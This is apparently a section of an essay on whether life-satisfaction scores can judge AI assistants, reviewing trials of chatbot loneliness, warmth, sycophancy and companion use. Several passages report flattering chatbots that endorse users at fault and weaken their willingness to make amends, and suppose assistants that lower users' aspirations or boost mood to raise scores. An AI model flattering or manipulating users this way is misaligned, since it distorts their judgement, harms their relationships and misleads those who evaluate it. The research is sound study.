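In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed how a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI affected wellbeing. Shi and colleagues found that people in the same trial became more willing to confide in a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed to ChatGPT or spoke with one of two voice versions, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less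 lonely than at the start and also saw slightly less of other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their answers at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

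People who had personal conversations with ChatGPT reported slightly less emotional dependence on it than people who talked about whatever they liked, though they were slightly lonelier. Yet in Shi and colleagues' analysis, the people who discussed personal matters were the ones who became less likely to choose a human to confide in. A person may start taking her troubles to a chatbot without feeling dependent on it.

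*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of Flourish, a student wellbeing app, at several universities. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups as students settled in, but it fell faster among those with the app, and their sense of belonging rose. The gains were very small, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04, but they are credible because the analysis included everyone given the app, even those who hardly opened it.

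The researchers suspect that the gains came from the app encouraging students to do things with or for other people, such as thanking a friend. If they are right, the app raised students' scores by improving their lives. Students' answers about loneliness and belonging can't confirm this, because they could have given the same answers if the app had only taught them to expect fewer friends.

### Liking and wanting

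Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while they like it less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with AI by asking 2,028 participants to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a direction in its internal activity that strengthens a trait when added and weakens it when subtracted. This gave them five versions of the model. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British policy debates.

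In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' study, people rated warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones. Ganuthula and colleagues expect satisfaction with AI to fade as people take its abilities for granted. Kirk and colleagues' results fit that expectation only for warmth, since ratings of helpfulness stayed level.

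Wanting, by contrast, increased. People's sadness at ending their conversations rose by about 2 points a week and was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study as much as attachment built up over the month.

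Because people may misreport their attachment, Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose, at the end of the study, between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44 percent who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than the rest (65.6 against 35.9), so individuals' reports matched their behaviour. However, warm versions of the model as a group made people sadder to leave but not significantly more likely to say goodbye, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

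Kirk and colleagues then classified participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed, and 23 percent had come to want the model more while liking it less. That figure alone is little cause for alarm, because about a quarter of people would have ended up in this group if everyone's ratings had changed at random. The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. There was about one more for every 11 people when the comparison was between discussing emotional matters with a warm version and discussing politics with a cold one.

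Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05), which is precise enough to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm within a month. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

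People who discussed emotional matters daily ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, though they had found the model a little more likeable. They fared about as well as a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, while those who discussed politics fared better than that group. The emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, and the political ones may have helped. This remains a guess because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and users may instead have enjoyed something that was bad for them.

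### Flattering answers

Trials of sycophantic chatbots can compare how much people approve of an answer with how it affects their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did, and they also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) gives the details of two experiments with 1,604 participants.

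In one study, researchers took disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, choosing cases in which readers had blamed the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. Those who read the flattering answer rated the writer's conduct about 2 points more right on a 7-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also gave the AI's answer a higher rating.

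In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The flattering version made them feel about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. No panel of readers judged these quarrels, so some participants may have been right and needed the support. Participants also only stated how willing they were to make amends, and nobody checked whether they later did.

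*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. Its main trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was often considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend.

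The flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations). They spent as much time with others as before and felt about as well understood by them, but their standard of comparison had changed. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller the gap, the less satisfied people were with their social lives.

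The trial is the best support so far for the third premise, because random assignment to a chatbot changed how people rated a part of their lives that had apparently stayed the same. The chatbot raised people's standards for their friends and their satisfaction fell, which is the opposite of the change that worries critics of satisfaction measures. A satisfaction survey would have counted against the flattering chatbot, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in how people felt from day to day.

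Users' approval would have counted in the flattering chatbot's favour. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective. A company that offered all three and promoted the most popular would therefore promote the flattering one.

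### A year with companion chatbots

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. It surveyed 439 of them again an average of twelve months later. Its measure of wellbeing averages responses to six statements, one of which is "I am satisfied with my life." The other five cover good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from other people.

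Most people who used Character.AI intensively at the start were still doing so a year later, and those who were had slightly lower wellbeing. The association between early intensive use and lower wellbeing through continued use was 0.03 standard deviations. Intensive users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that lost time with other people explains only a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and lower wellbeing. It accounts for 0.02 standard deviations, and 0.06 remain. They nevertheless conclude that lost time with others mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, because the rest is no longer statistically significant once they allow for it. That remaining part is larger, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

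The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing and current use. Someone whose friends had moved away could have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot for company. When the researchers replaced current use with simulated figures closer to what people had reported a year earlier, the link with wellbeing weakened. That would be expected if unhappiness drives use, though it also fits an effect of recent use on wellbeing.

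The difference between the two surveys' averages does not reliably show how life satisfaction changed over a year of chatbot use. Average agreement with the life satisfaction statement was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. But the first average includes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, and people with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the study provides the least information about the people it was designed to follow.

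### Reports compared with other evidence

Some studies measured more than people's feelings and their opinions of the AI, but not all of those used evidence from a source other than the participants.

| Study | What people reported | What else the researchers measured | Did the two move together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Heavier users were lonelier | Time spent with ChatGPT | Yes |
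| Kirk and colleagues | Users of warm versions were sadder to leave | Whether people stayed to say goodbye | For individuals, but not between warm and cold versions |
| Cheng and colleagues, Reddit disputes | Flattering answers were better | Other readers' verdict on the same disputes | No, people preferred the answer that contradicted the verdict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Dealings with others were less satisfying | People's own estimates of time with others | No, satisfaction fell and time did not |
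| Zhang and colleagues | Intensive users had lower wellbeing | People's own estimates of time with others | Yes |

The experiments on flattery come closest to showing users who were content despite losing something. Participants approved of answers that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, and in the Reddit cases outsiders had already judged the quarrel to be their fault. A person who treats real quarrels this way for years could lose friends and remain sure that she was in the right. But the participants were content with an answer and with their own conduct, and nobody asked how satisfied they were with their lives.

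The results on liking and wanting do not show reported wellbeing hiding a loss, though they may look as if they do. People who want a chatbot more and like it less are not content with it, and their questionnaires showed no gain in wellbeing. Heavy users of ChatGPT and Character.AI reported being lonelier or less well, so their answers did not hide a loss of company either. If using chatbots made people happy without friends, we would expect the people who had withdrawn most to report that they were doing fine.

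The fourth premise, that AI use takes real opportunities away from people, has the weakest support. The studies that link chatbot use to less time with others let people choose how much they used the chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering or neutral chatbots and found no difference in how much time they spent with others. But the study lasted three weeks, which may be too short for friendships to lapse.

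Approval of a conversation also did not track satisfaction with life in these studies. People gave higher ratings to warm and flattering chatbots, but their scores on wellbeing scales hardly moved or, for their social lives, fell. Training on conversation ratings would therefore mislead a developer in ways that tracking users' wellbeing might not. Kirk and colleagues note that ratings from a single conversation overstate how much people will like a warm model a month later. They also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them getting steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was not far from the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial.

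### What short trials cannot show

The argument against satisfaction as an anchor concerns people who slowly come to expect less. Suppose an assistant lowered the aspirations of Daniel, the laid-off warehouse worker, halfway to his reduced circumstances over a year. His aspirations began 3 points above his circumstances, so after four weeks they would have fallen by about 0.16 points. If satisfaction answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial comparing final answers would need about 2,600 people in each group to detect a change that small reliably. They would all also need to have suffered a loss like Daniel's, but the trials recruited from the general population, and most participants had presumably not just lost their jobs.

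Participants also differ from ordinary users in that researchers paid them to talk to a chatbot on a schedule, often about topics from a list. Many came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. Some of the people at greatest risk would never sign up, or would stop answering. The trials by Ibrahim and by Kirk also used models from 2024, and Ibrahim's chatbots forgot each conversation once it ended. An assistant that remembers a user for years might have more influence, although Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference over a month.

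Hardly any of these studies measure life satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues included it as one of six statements and analysed only the average. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but these do not show whether the AI use or the symptoms came first, and they do not cover how people judge their lives. The studies therefore cannot show whether regular users would answer the OECD's question with a higher or lower number than they would have without AI.

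Nobody appears to have tested the claim that years of AI use can keep reported life satisfaction steady while people's lives get worse. A test would have to follow users and comparable non-users for several years, ask both groups about their lives as a whole, and collect records of their work, health and friendships that do not depend on their own answers.

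## Defences of satisfaction measures and proposed repairs

Defenders of life satisfaction as a measure can point to its record in research and public policy. They argue that people's scores predict what they later do, that people are the best judges of their own lives, and that a measure can be useful without being perfect. They developed these arguments with governments in mind. But an AI assistant, unlike a government, may influence what people expect from life through daily conversation, so a defence that works for public policy may not work for AI assistants.

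### Scores that predict decisions

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) use evidence about behaviour to defend satisfaction scores against the objection, made by many economists, that they are made-up numbers because feelings have no units. People who are unhappy with a job, a home or a partner are more likely to leave, and researchers can observe the leaving even though they can't observe the unhappiness. If people leave more often the lower they score, all the way down the scale, the scores must at least roughly follow people's feelings.

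Kaiser and Oswald used yearly surveys from Germany (1984–2018), Britain (1996–2020) and Australia (2001–2020), with about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health. The researchers then checked whether the same people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year. They compared predictions of these events based only on the relevant satisfaction score with predictions based on a set of facts that included income, education, employment, marital status, children and region.

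The table shows the share of the variation in each event that each of the two models explains (adjusted R²). The model that uses the score comes first.

| Event in the following year | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing job | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
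| Going into hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single score does better in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a small margin. Both models also include a constant for each person, which probably accounts for much of every figure in the table. The constant absorbs anything about a person that rarely changes, such as education, so it puts the model based on facts at a disadvantage. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the single score than they first appear.

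The shape of the relationship is better evidence. In all three countries, the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people only with themselves: people whose job satisfaction was below their own average were more likely than usual to leave the job the next year. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10 percent probability of quitting.

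Kaiser and Oswald's finding that satisfaction ratings predict whether people leave a situation is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are meaningless, and it is good enough for ordinary policy. But it has two limits. First, they tested satisfaction with parts of life, not with life as a whole. The evidence for life satisfaction comes from other studies, such as research cited in *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019), in which single people's life satisfaction predicted whether they would marry. Second, people can only leave if they have somewhere to go. A widow who depends on her husband's family will stay however she feels, so her behaviour can't confirm or refute her answer. Kaiser and Oswald don't know whether their pattern holds in poorer countries.

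If an AI system influenced both people's satisfaction scores and their decisions, the scores could still predict the decisions. Suppose that 500 workers rate their jobs 6 and another 500 rate them 4, and that each year 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second quit. An assistant then persuades 200 of the less satisfied workers that their jobs are as good as they can hope for. They feel better, answer 6, and quit at the same rate as everyone else who answers 6. Twenty fewer people leave each year, and a researcher who repeated Kaiser and Oswald's test would find that the scores predict quitting as well as before. The scores would be accurate reports of how people felt, but if better jobs were available, the assistant would have kept twenty people a year from taking them.

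The test would do better if the assistant changed only how people use the scale. The 200 workers would then answer 6 but still quit at a rate of 20 percent, and the quitting rate among people who answer 6 would rise from 10 to about 13 percent. A large survey could detect that rise. The test could also raise a false alarm, because an assistant that found vacancies and wrote applications would make it easier for people to leave jobs they only mildly disliked. That would change the link between scores and quitting even though the scores were as accurate as before.

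Predictive validity therefore defends satisfaction measures against the epistemic argument that reports misrepresent feelings, but not against the axiological argument that people can feel content with a life that is going badly. Frijters and colleagues cite a British finding that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were the quickest to leave unemployment. Perhaps distress makes people search harder, or perhaps those who miss work most also have the best prospects. If distress does make people search harder, an assistant that eased the distress of Daniel, the laid-off warehouse worker, could keep him out of work for longer, and his high satisfaction score would correctly predict that he would stay unemployed.

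It would be harder for an assistant to preserve the link between wellbeing and health. Frijters and colleagues describe a study of 180 American nuns who had written short sketches of their lives when they joined their order. Those who wrote more positively were more likely to be alive some sixty years later. An assistant might persuade someone to report a higher score, but it would be unlikely to lengthen her life by doing so. If high scores stopped predicting good health among heavy AI users, researchers would have reason to suspect the scores, though a change in survival might take decades to appear.

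### People as judges of their own lives

The second defence is about who should weigh one goal against another. Layard and De Neve (2023) point out in *The Case for Wellbeing* that a government with several goals needs some way to decide whether a policy that improves health but reduces income is worthwhile. They distrust an index built on analysts' arbitrary weights and prefer to let each citizen apply her own, a position also taken in the World Happiness Report. Frijters and colleagues similarly praise life satisfaction because it puts individuals "at the top of the judgement tree".

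Binder (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being Capabilities*, compares satisfaction research with Sen's capability approach. Critics have called the capability approach paternalistic because, in an extreme case, officials who applied it might declare a person well off when she does not think so herself. Binder sees a risk of paternalism in satisfaction research too. If officials learn that marriage raises satisfaction on average and then promote it to everyone, they ignore the people whom marriage would make miserable.

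This defence is strong in ordinary policy. The woman who lost the use of her legs rated her life satisfaction at 7, and an official who overruled her rating would probably be wrong. But respecting people's judgement is not the same as raising their satisfaction, because people do not always choose what they expect to satisfy them most.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, measured how often people choose the option they think would make them happier. They gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 Americans, drawn from a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample and the students of Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them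 a happier life or, in some versions, more satisfaction with life.

The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. In Denver they agreed more often when the question was about life satisfaction (89 percent) than about happiness (83 percent), which favours life satisfaction as a stand-in for what people want. The disagreements were systematic. In the Denver version of the sleep question, 12 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and 1 percent said the reverse. The answers agreed least in the scenarios that students considered typical of important decisions in their lives. When Cornell students chose between following an interest and pursuing a career, 35 percent of those who expected a difference in happiness thought the interest would make them happier but would choose the career.

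Benjamin and colleagues found that people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain such choices. Defenders can fairly reply that these things add little, since Frijters and colleagues report that expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this to 41 percent. The choices were also hypothetical, and some of the students may have been mistaken about what would make them happy. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, Benjamin's group found that even very well-informed people do not always put happiness first.

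A measure that agrees with people's choices about four times in five is a reasonable guide for most government decisions. It is less reasonable as the only aim of an assistant that advises a student on her career. An assistant that maximised her satisfaction would steer her toward work that interests her even if she cared more about providing for her family, and she would be right to call that paternalistic.

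AI also changes what the 83 percent figure could show. People increasingly ask chatbots for advice, and a student might ask one which option would make her happier. If the answer shaped both her expectation and her choice, the two would agree more often, but her choices would not necessarily be better.

The case against paternalism faces a further difficulty when an AI system has shaped the judgement that everyone is supposed to respect. Anti-paternalists object when one party imposes its view of a good life on another, and an assistant that teaches Daniel to think of a day of television as a good day comes close to doing that. An official who then accepts his 7 out of respect for his judgement is partly accepting the assistant's judgement. Anti-paternalists, who care about people's authority over their own lives, therefore have reason to distrust his score.

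Defenders of satisfaction measures reasonably reply that the people who write lists of what makes a life good are also influenced by AI. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, want to judge AI by its effect on people's capabilities, but they point out that technology can change how people understand a capability, as social media has changed how people think about personal relationships. A committee that revised its list after twenty years of companion chatbots might count a chatbot as a close relationship, and Daniel's lonely evenings would then meet the standard.

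The rejoinder shows that no standard is entirely fixed, but changes to the wording of a written list are easier to see. If a committee removes human friendship from its list, anyone can compare the two versions and ask why, whereas satisfaction scores do not record the change when millions of people each come to expect a little less of friendship. A list's meaning can still drift unnoticed if people come to read the same words differently, so the committee would have to say in some detail what it means by a friend.

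### Useful despite distortion

Taylor made the third defence in 2014. He accepts that adaptation distorts the scores, and argues that the amount of distortion depends on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist may see a real improvement where an objective list theorist sees a misleading score. Taylor thinks that on any plausible theory adaptation sometimes distorts the scores, but never enough to make them invalid. He recommends taking steps to reduce the distortion and using objective measures alongside subjective ones, though he admits that this does not fully solve the problem.

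The evidence on adaptation supports this for ordinary policy. People do not fully get used to unemployment or poverty, so their satisfaction scores still reflect the harms that governments most need to know about. Frijters and colleagues compare satisfaction measures to quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to judge treatments by combining how long patients live with how good their health is. The first versions were crude, and researchers challenged and improved them over decades, but even the early ones helped officials compare treatments.

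The defence depends on an assumption about where the distortion comes from. Write a change in reported satisfaction as the sum of two parts:

reported change = real change + distortion

When officials choose between two bus routes, the distortion is probably about the same for both, since neither route affects what people expect of life. It cancels out, and the route with the larger reported gain is the better one. But suppose that assistant A improves its users' lives by 0.1 points and distorts nothing, while assistant B makes their lives 0.1 points worse but lowers their standards enough to add 0.3 to its score. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2, so a government or company that goes by the scores will choose B. Among many assistants, the one with the highest score is likely to have a large distortion, even if most have hardly any.

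Satisfaction measures can also be distorted when governments use them. Binder reports the criticism that once a national happiness index matters, politicians will manipulate it and citizens will misreport their happiness to influence policy. An assistant, though, may change people's standards during an ordinary conversation. A measure that is sometimes distorted is good enough for judging bus routes, but before using one to judge assistants, researchers would have to show that the distortion is small or similar across the assistants they compare.

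### Informed and autonomous satisfaction

Some repairs change what counts as satisfaction, and others change how researchers collect answers or whom they ask. The best-known repair of the first kind comes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner. His earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), examines the hedonism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. Bentham thought all pleasures share a certain feeling, while Sidgwick thought they share only the fact that people find them desirable. On both views, pleasure is purely a state of mind, so a life could go well even if everything the person believed about it were false.

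In a 1996 book, Sumner proposed that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, provided the person is informed and autonomous. He would accept people's reports of their own satisfaction unless there is reason to think they lack relevant information or someone has manipulated them. The user of Nozick's experience machine fails the requirement to be informed if learning the truth would make her less satisfied. So does a factory worker who is happy with his job only because his employer has hidden the danger of the chemicals he handles.

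This repair would exclude some contentment shaped by AI. If Daniel is content because his assistant has falsely convinced him that nobody his age finds work, his satisfaction is not informed. Researchers could test for such cases by giving accurate information, such as details of local vacancies and training, to a random half of an assistant's users and then asking all the users how satisfied they are. If the informed half were less satisfied, their contentment had depended partly on not knowing this information.

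It would miss an assistant that is honest but selective. Daniel could know all about the vacancies and still have lost interest in them after the assistant had spent months telling him true stories about people who are worse off. The only question left would be whether he is autonomous, and no survey item measures that, because he would judge any change in his views by his present standards.

The condition also brings back the problem that satisfaction measures were supposed to avoid, because someone has to decide whose contentment counts. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* makes this point about theories that equate wellbeing with satisfied desires. Defenders of these theories deal with adaptation by setting stricter requirements for which desires count, and each stricter requirement gives officials more grounds to override what people want.

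An assistant could also interfere with the information test. Most people who received the leaflet on vacancies could ask their assistant what it meant for them. If the assistant answered accurately but added that the jobs were tiring and the commute long, they might end up both informed and content.

### Measuring feelings as they happen

Lowered aspirations and changes in how people use the scale should both influence answers about the present moment less than answers about life as a whole. Some researchers would therefore replace life satisfaction with repeated measurements of affect.

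Besides experience sampling and general questions about yesterday, Layard and De Neve describe day reconstruction, in which people go through the previous day hour by hour. Daniel Kahneman's team used this method with about 900 women in Texas and scored each activity by subtracting negative feelings from positive ones. The average score was 4.0 for socialising, 3.0 for computer and internet use, and 2.6 for commuting.

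Frijters and colleagues consider the method unsuitable as a main measure for government because it can require hundreds of answers about a single day and people leave out embarrassing episodes. It also produces results they find hard to believe, such as the finding that unemployment does not make people unhappy. Whether or not that finding is right, a standard based on affect could overlook unemployment, one of the harms that life satisfaction detects best.

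Sampling people's feelings would catch an assistant that had taught a miserable man to call his life satisfactory, because he would still feel bad from day to day. It would miss the man who gave up the cello, because his easy evenings are pleasant. AI systems can also probably influence mood more easily than any other part of wellbeing, as suggested by the brief lift in mood from the warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues studied. A company that wanted better scores could have its assistant cheer people up several times a day.

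Other measures of feelings would be even easier to corrupt. Layard and De Neve mention that researchers can estimate people's mood from the positive and negative words in their social media posts, but this method will reveal little about someone whose AI assistant writes her posts.

Day reconstruction also produces a useful record of how people spend their time, because they list what they did and whom they were with before recalling how they felt. The Texan women socialised for an average of 2.3 hours a day. If that figure fell year after year among an assistant's users, researchers would have a reason to investigate, however good the users said they felt. The record still depends on what people choose to report, and some may be embarrassed to say they spent four hours with a chatbot.

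### Asking again after a period without AI

A researcher could also ask people to stop using an assistant for a month or two and then rate their lives again. If their contentment came from the assistant's daily reassurance, it should fade.

Daniel's case shows that pausing the assistant would reveal contentment that depends on its continued influence, but not contentment that lasts without it. His reported satisfaction is 7 plus his circumstances minus his aspirations, and he is out of work, with circumstances of 3. Suppose the assistant has lowered his aspirations to 0, so that he reports 10. If his aspirations then move halfway back toward his circumstances in each month without it, he reports 8.5 after one month and 7.75 after two, and the researcher learns that the assistant was inflating his score. But if the assistant had lowered his aspirations only to 3, they would already match his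 circumstances and would stay there, so he would report 7 both before and after the pause.

A drop in satisfaction could also mean that people miss real help or are going through a brief withdrawal, so researchers would need to ask them more than once. People would also have to agree to the pause, and the most attached users are the most likely to refuse.

The answers are also noisy. Layard and De Neve cite a study in which people's life satisfaction answers two weeks apart correlated at only 0.55. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points even when nothing has happened, so one person's change means very little. To detect an average change of 0.2 points reliably, a trial would need about 1,400 people who paused and 1,400 who did not. That is feasible for a large company or a national statistical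 office, but few academic studies of chatbots have been that large.

As AI spreads, a real pause from it will become harder to arrange. A person can close a chatbot, but she cannot close the systems that her employer, her doctor and her friends use. If AI assistants have changed what her friends expect of life, a month without her own assistant will not restore the comparisons she used to make.

### Comparing users with people who use little AI

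Comparison groups are standard in policy research. Frijters and colleagues want councils, firms and schools to try out ways of raising wellbeing, and a central body to collect the results on what works where. For AI, a comparison with people who use little of it would show whether a recovery credited to an assistant would have happened anyway.

Comparing the satisfaction of AI users and non-users does not isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups differ in other ways. Non-users may be older, poorer or more religious, and all of these could affect satisfaction. Random assignment solves this problem for a few weeks or months, but nobody can assign people to a decade without AI. AI also affects non-users, who read what AI systems write and compare themselves with AI users, so comparing the two groups misses any change that reaches everybody.

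Even a perfect comparison of users with non-users would not show how an assistant raised satisfaction. If users report 7 and non-users in the same circumstances report 6, the assistant may have improved users' lives in ways the researchers did not measure, or it may have lowered their standards. Researchers could narrow this down by using data from non-users to estimate how satisfaction depends on circumstances, and then predicting what each user would report if he judged his life as non-users do. If Daniel, an unemployed user, reports 7 and similar unemployed non-users average 4, his circumstances do not explain the gap of 3. The gap could reflect good care as easily as bad influence, but researchers can use such gaps to choose which cases to examine.

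Old surveys provide a comparison group that today's assistants could not have influenced. Kaiser and Oswald's data end in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, and record how satisfied tens of thousands of people were in good and bad circumstances. But these surveys will become outdated. In Harrison's analysis, the effect of unemployment on German scores had already shrunk before chatbots could have been the cause. In twenty years, researchers will struggle to tell which differences from the old surveys come from AI.

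### Satisfaction alongside other measures

Nearly all of these repairs work better if researchers also know about people's circumstances, which is why Taylor recommends combining subjective and objective measures. Researchers would interpret Daniel's 7 differently if they knew that he had been out of work for three years and that his forklift licence had expired. Measures of health, skills, relationships and opportunities would show losses that a satisfaction score can hide. Researchers would still need the score to detect problems the other measures miss, such as the misery of someone with a good job and perfect health.

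Layard and De Neve object that using a set of measures brings back the problem of how to weight them, and they conclude that coherent choice requires a single objective. They are right about final decisions, but a designer can use several measures to detect possible problems without weighting them. If users' satisfaction holds steady while their skills decline, that is reason enough to investigate.

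When a decision does need weights, the public can supply them instead of experts. *What Do People Want?*, by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, estimates how much people value a one-point improvement in each of 126 aspects of wellbeing. It draws on more than a million choices made by 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. A government could use such estimates to build an index that reflects citizens' priorities, which answers much of the complaint about arbitrary weights.

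But people's priorities can adapt too. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happiness, and healthier people were more likely to choose health. People may value what they already have, or they may have it because they value it. If the first explanation is right, users whose friendships had lapsed would give friendship less weight, and the index would count their loss as smaller than they once would have. Keeping the weights from an earlier survey would prevent this, but it would also ignore people who had good reasons to change their minds.

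Binder proposes a closer combination, which he calls subjective wellbeing capabilities. A government would ask what real opportunities people have to achieve satisfaction, rather than how satisfied they are. This deals with the widow who is at peace on very little, because she has few opportunities whatever she reports. Binder also expects it to help decide what belongs on the list, since research on satisfaction can guide that choice. Health, work and social relationships affect satisfaction in many countries, so they would qualify without a committee having to decide that they are good for people.

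Choosing what goes on the list by its effect on satisfaction could go wrong when AI influences how satisfied people are. If chatbots made lonely people content, new surveys would find that friendship no longer had much effect on satisfaction, and a list based on those surveys would drop it. The standard would then stop counting lonely people's lack of friends just when their contentment made it easiest to overlook. Estimates from before AI spread would be safer, though they would miss any new opportunities that AI had made important.

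Opportunities are harder to measure than outcomes. Ratti and Graves illustrate the difference with the capability approach's example of fasting and starving, in which two people eat equally little but only one could eat if she wanted to. They also stress that a technology expands people's opportunities only in the right conditions, as a bicycle does more for someone in the Netherlands than for someone in a desert. An AI tutor likewise adds little to the opportunities of a girl whose family will not let her use what she learns. Counting the people with access to an assistant would not show this, so researchers would have to ask what users can do with it that they could not before.

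AI can distort objective measures too. A student's essays may reflect her assistant's skill instead of her own, so her skills have to be tested without it. People asked how many close friends they have may count a chatbot, so researchers would do better to ask how many people they met in person last week. A company that knew which measures counted could also design its assistant to improve those and neglect the rest, although the assistant could raise scores on a supervised arithmetic test only by teaching people arithmetic.
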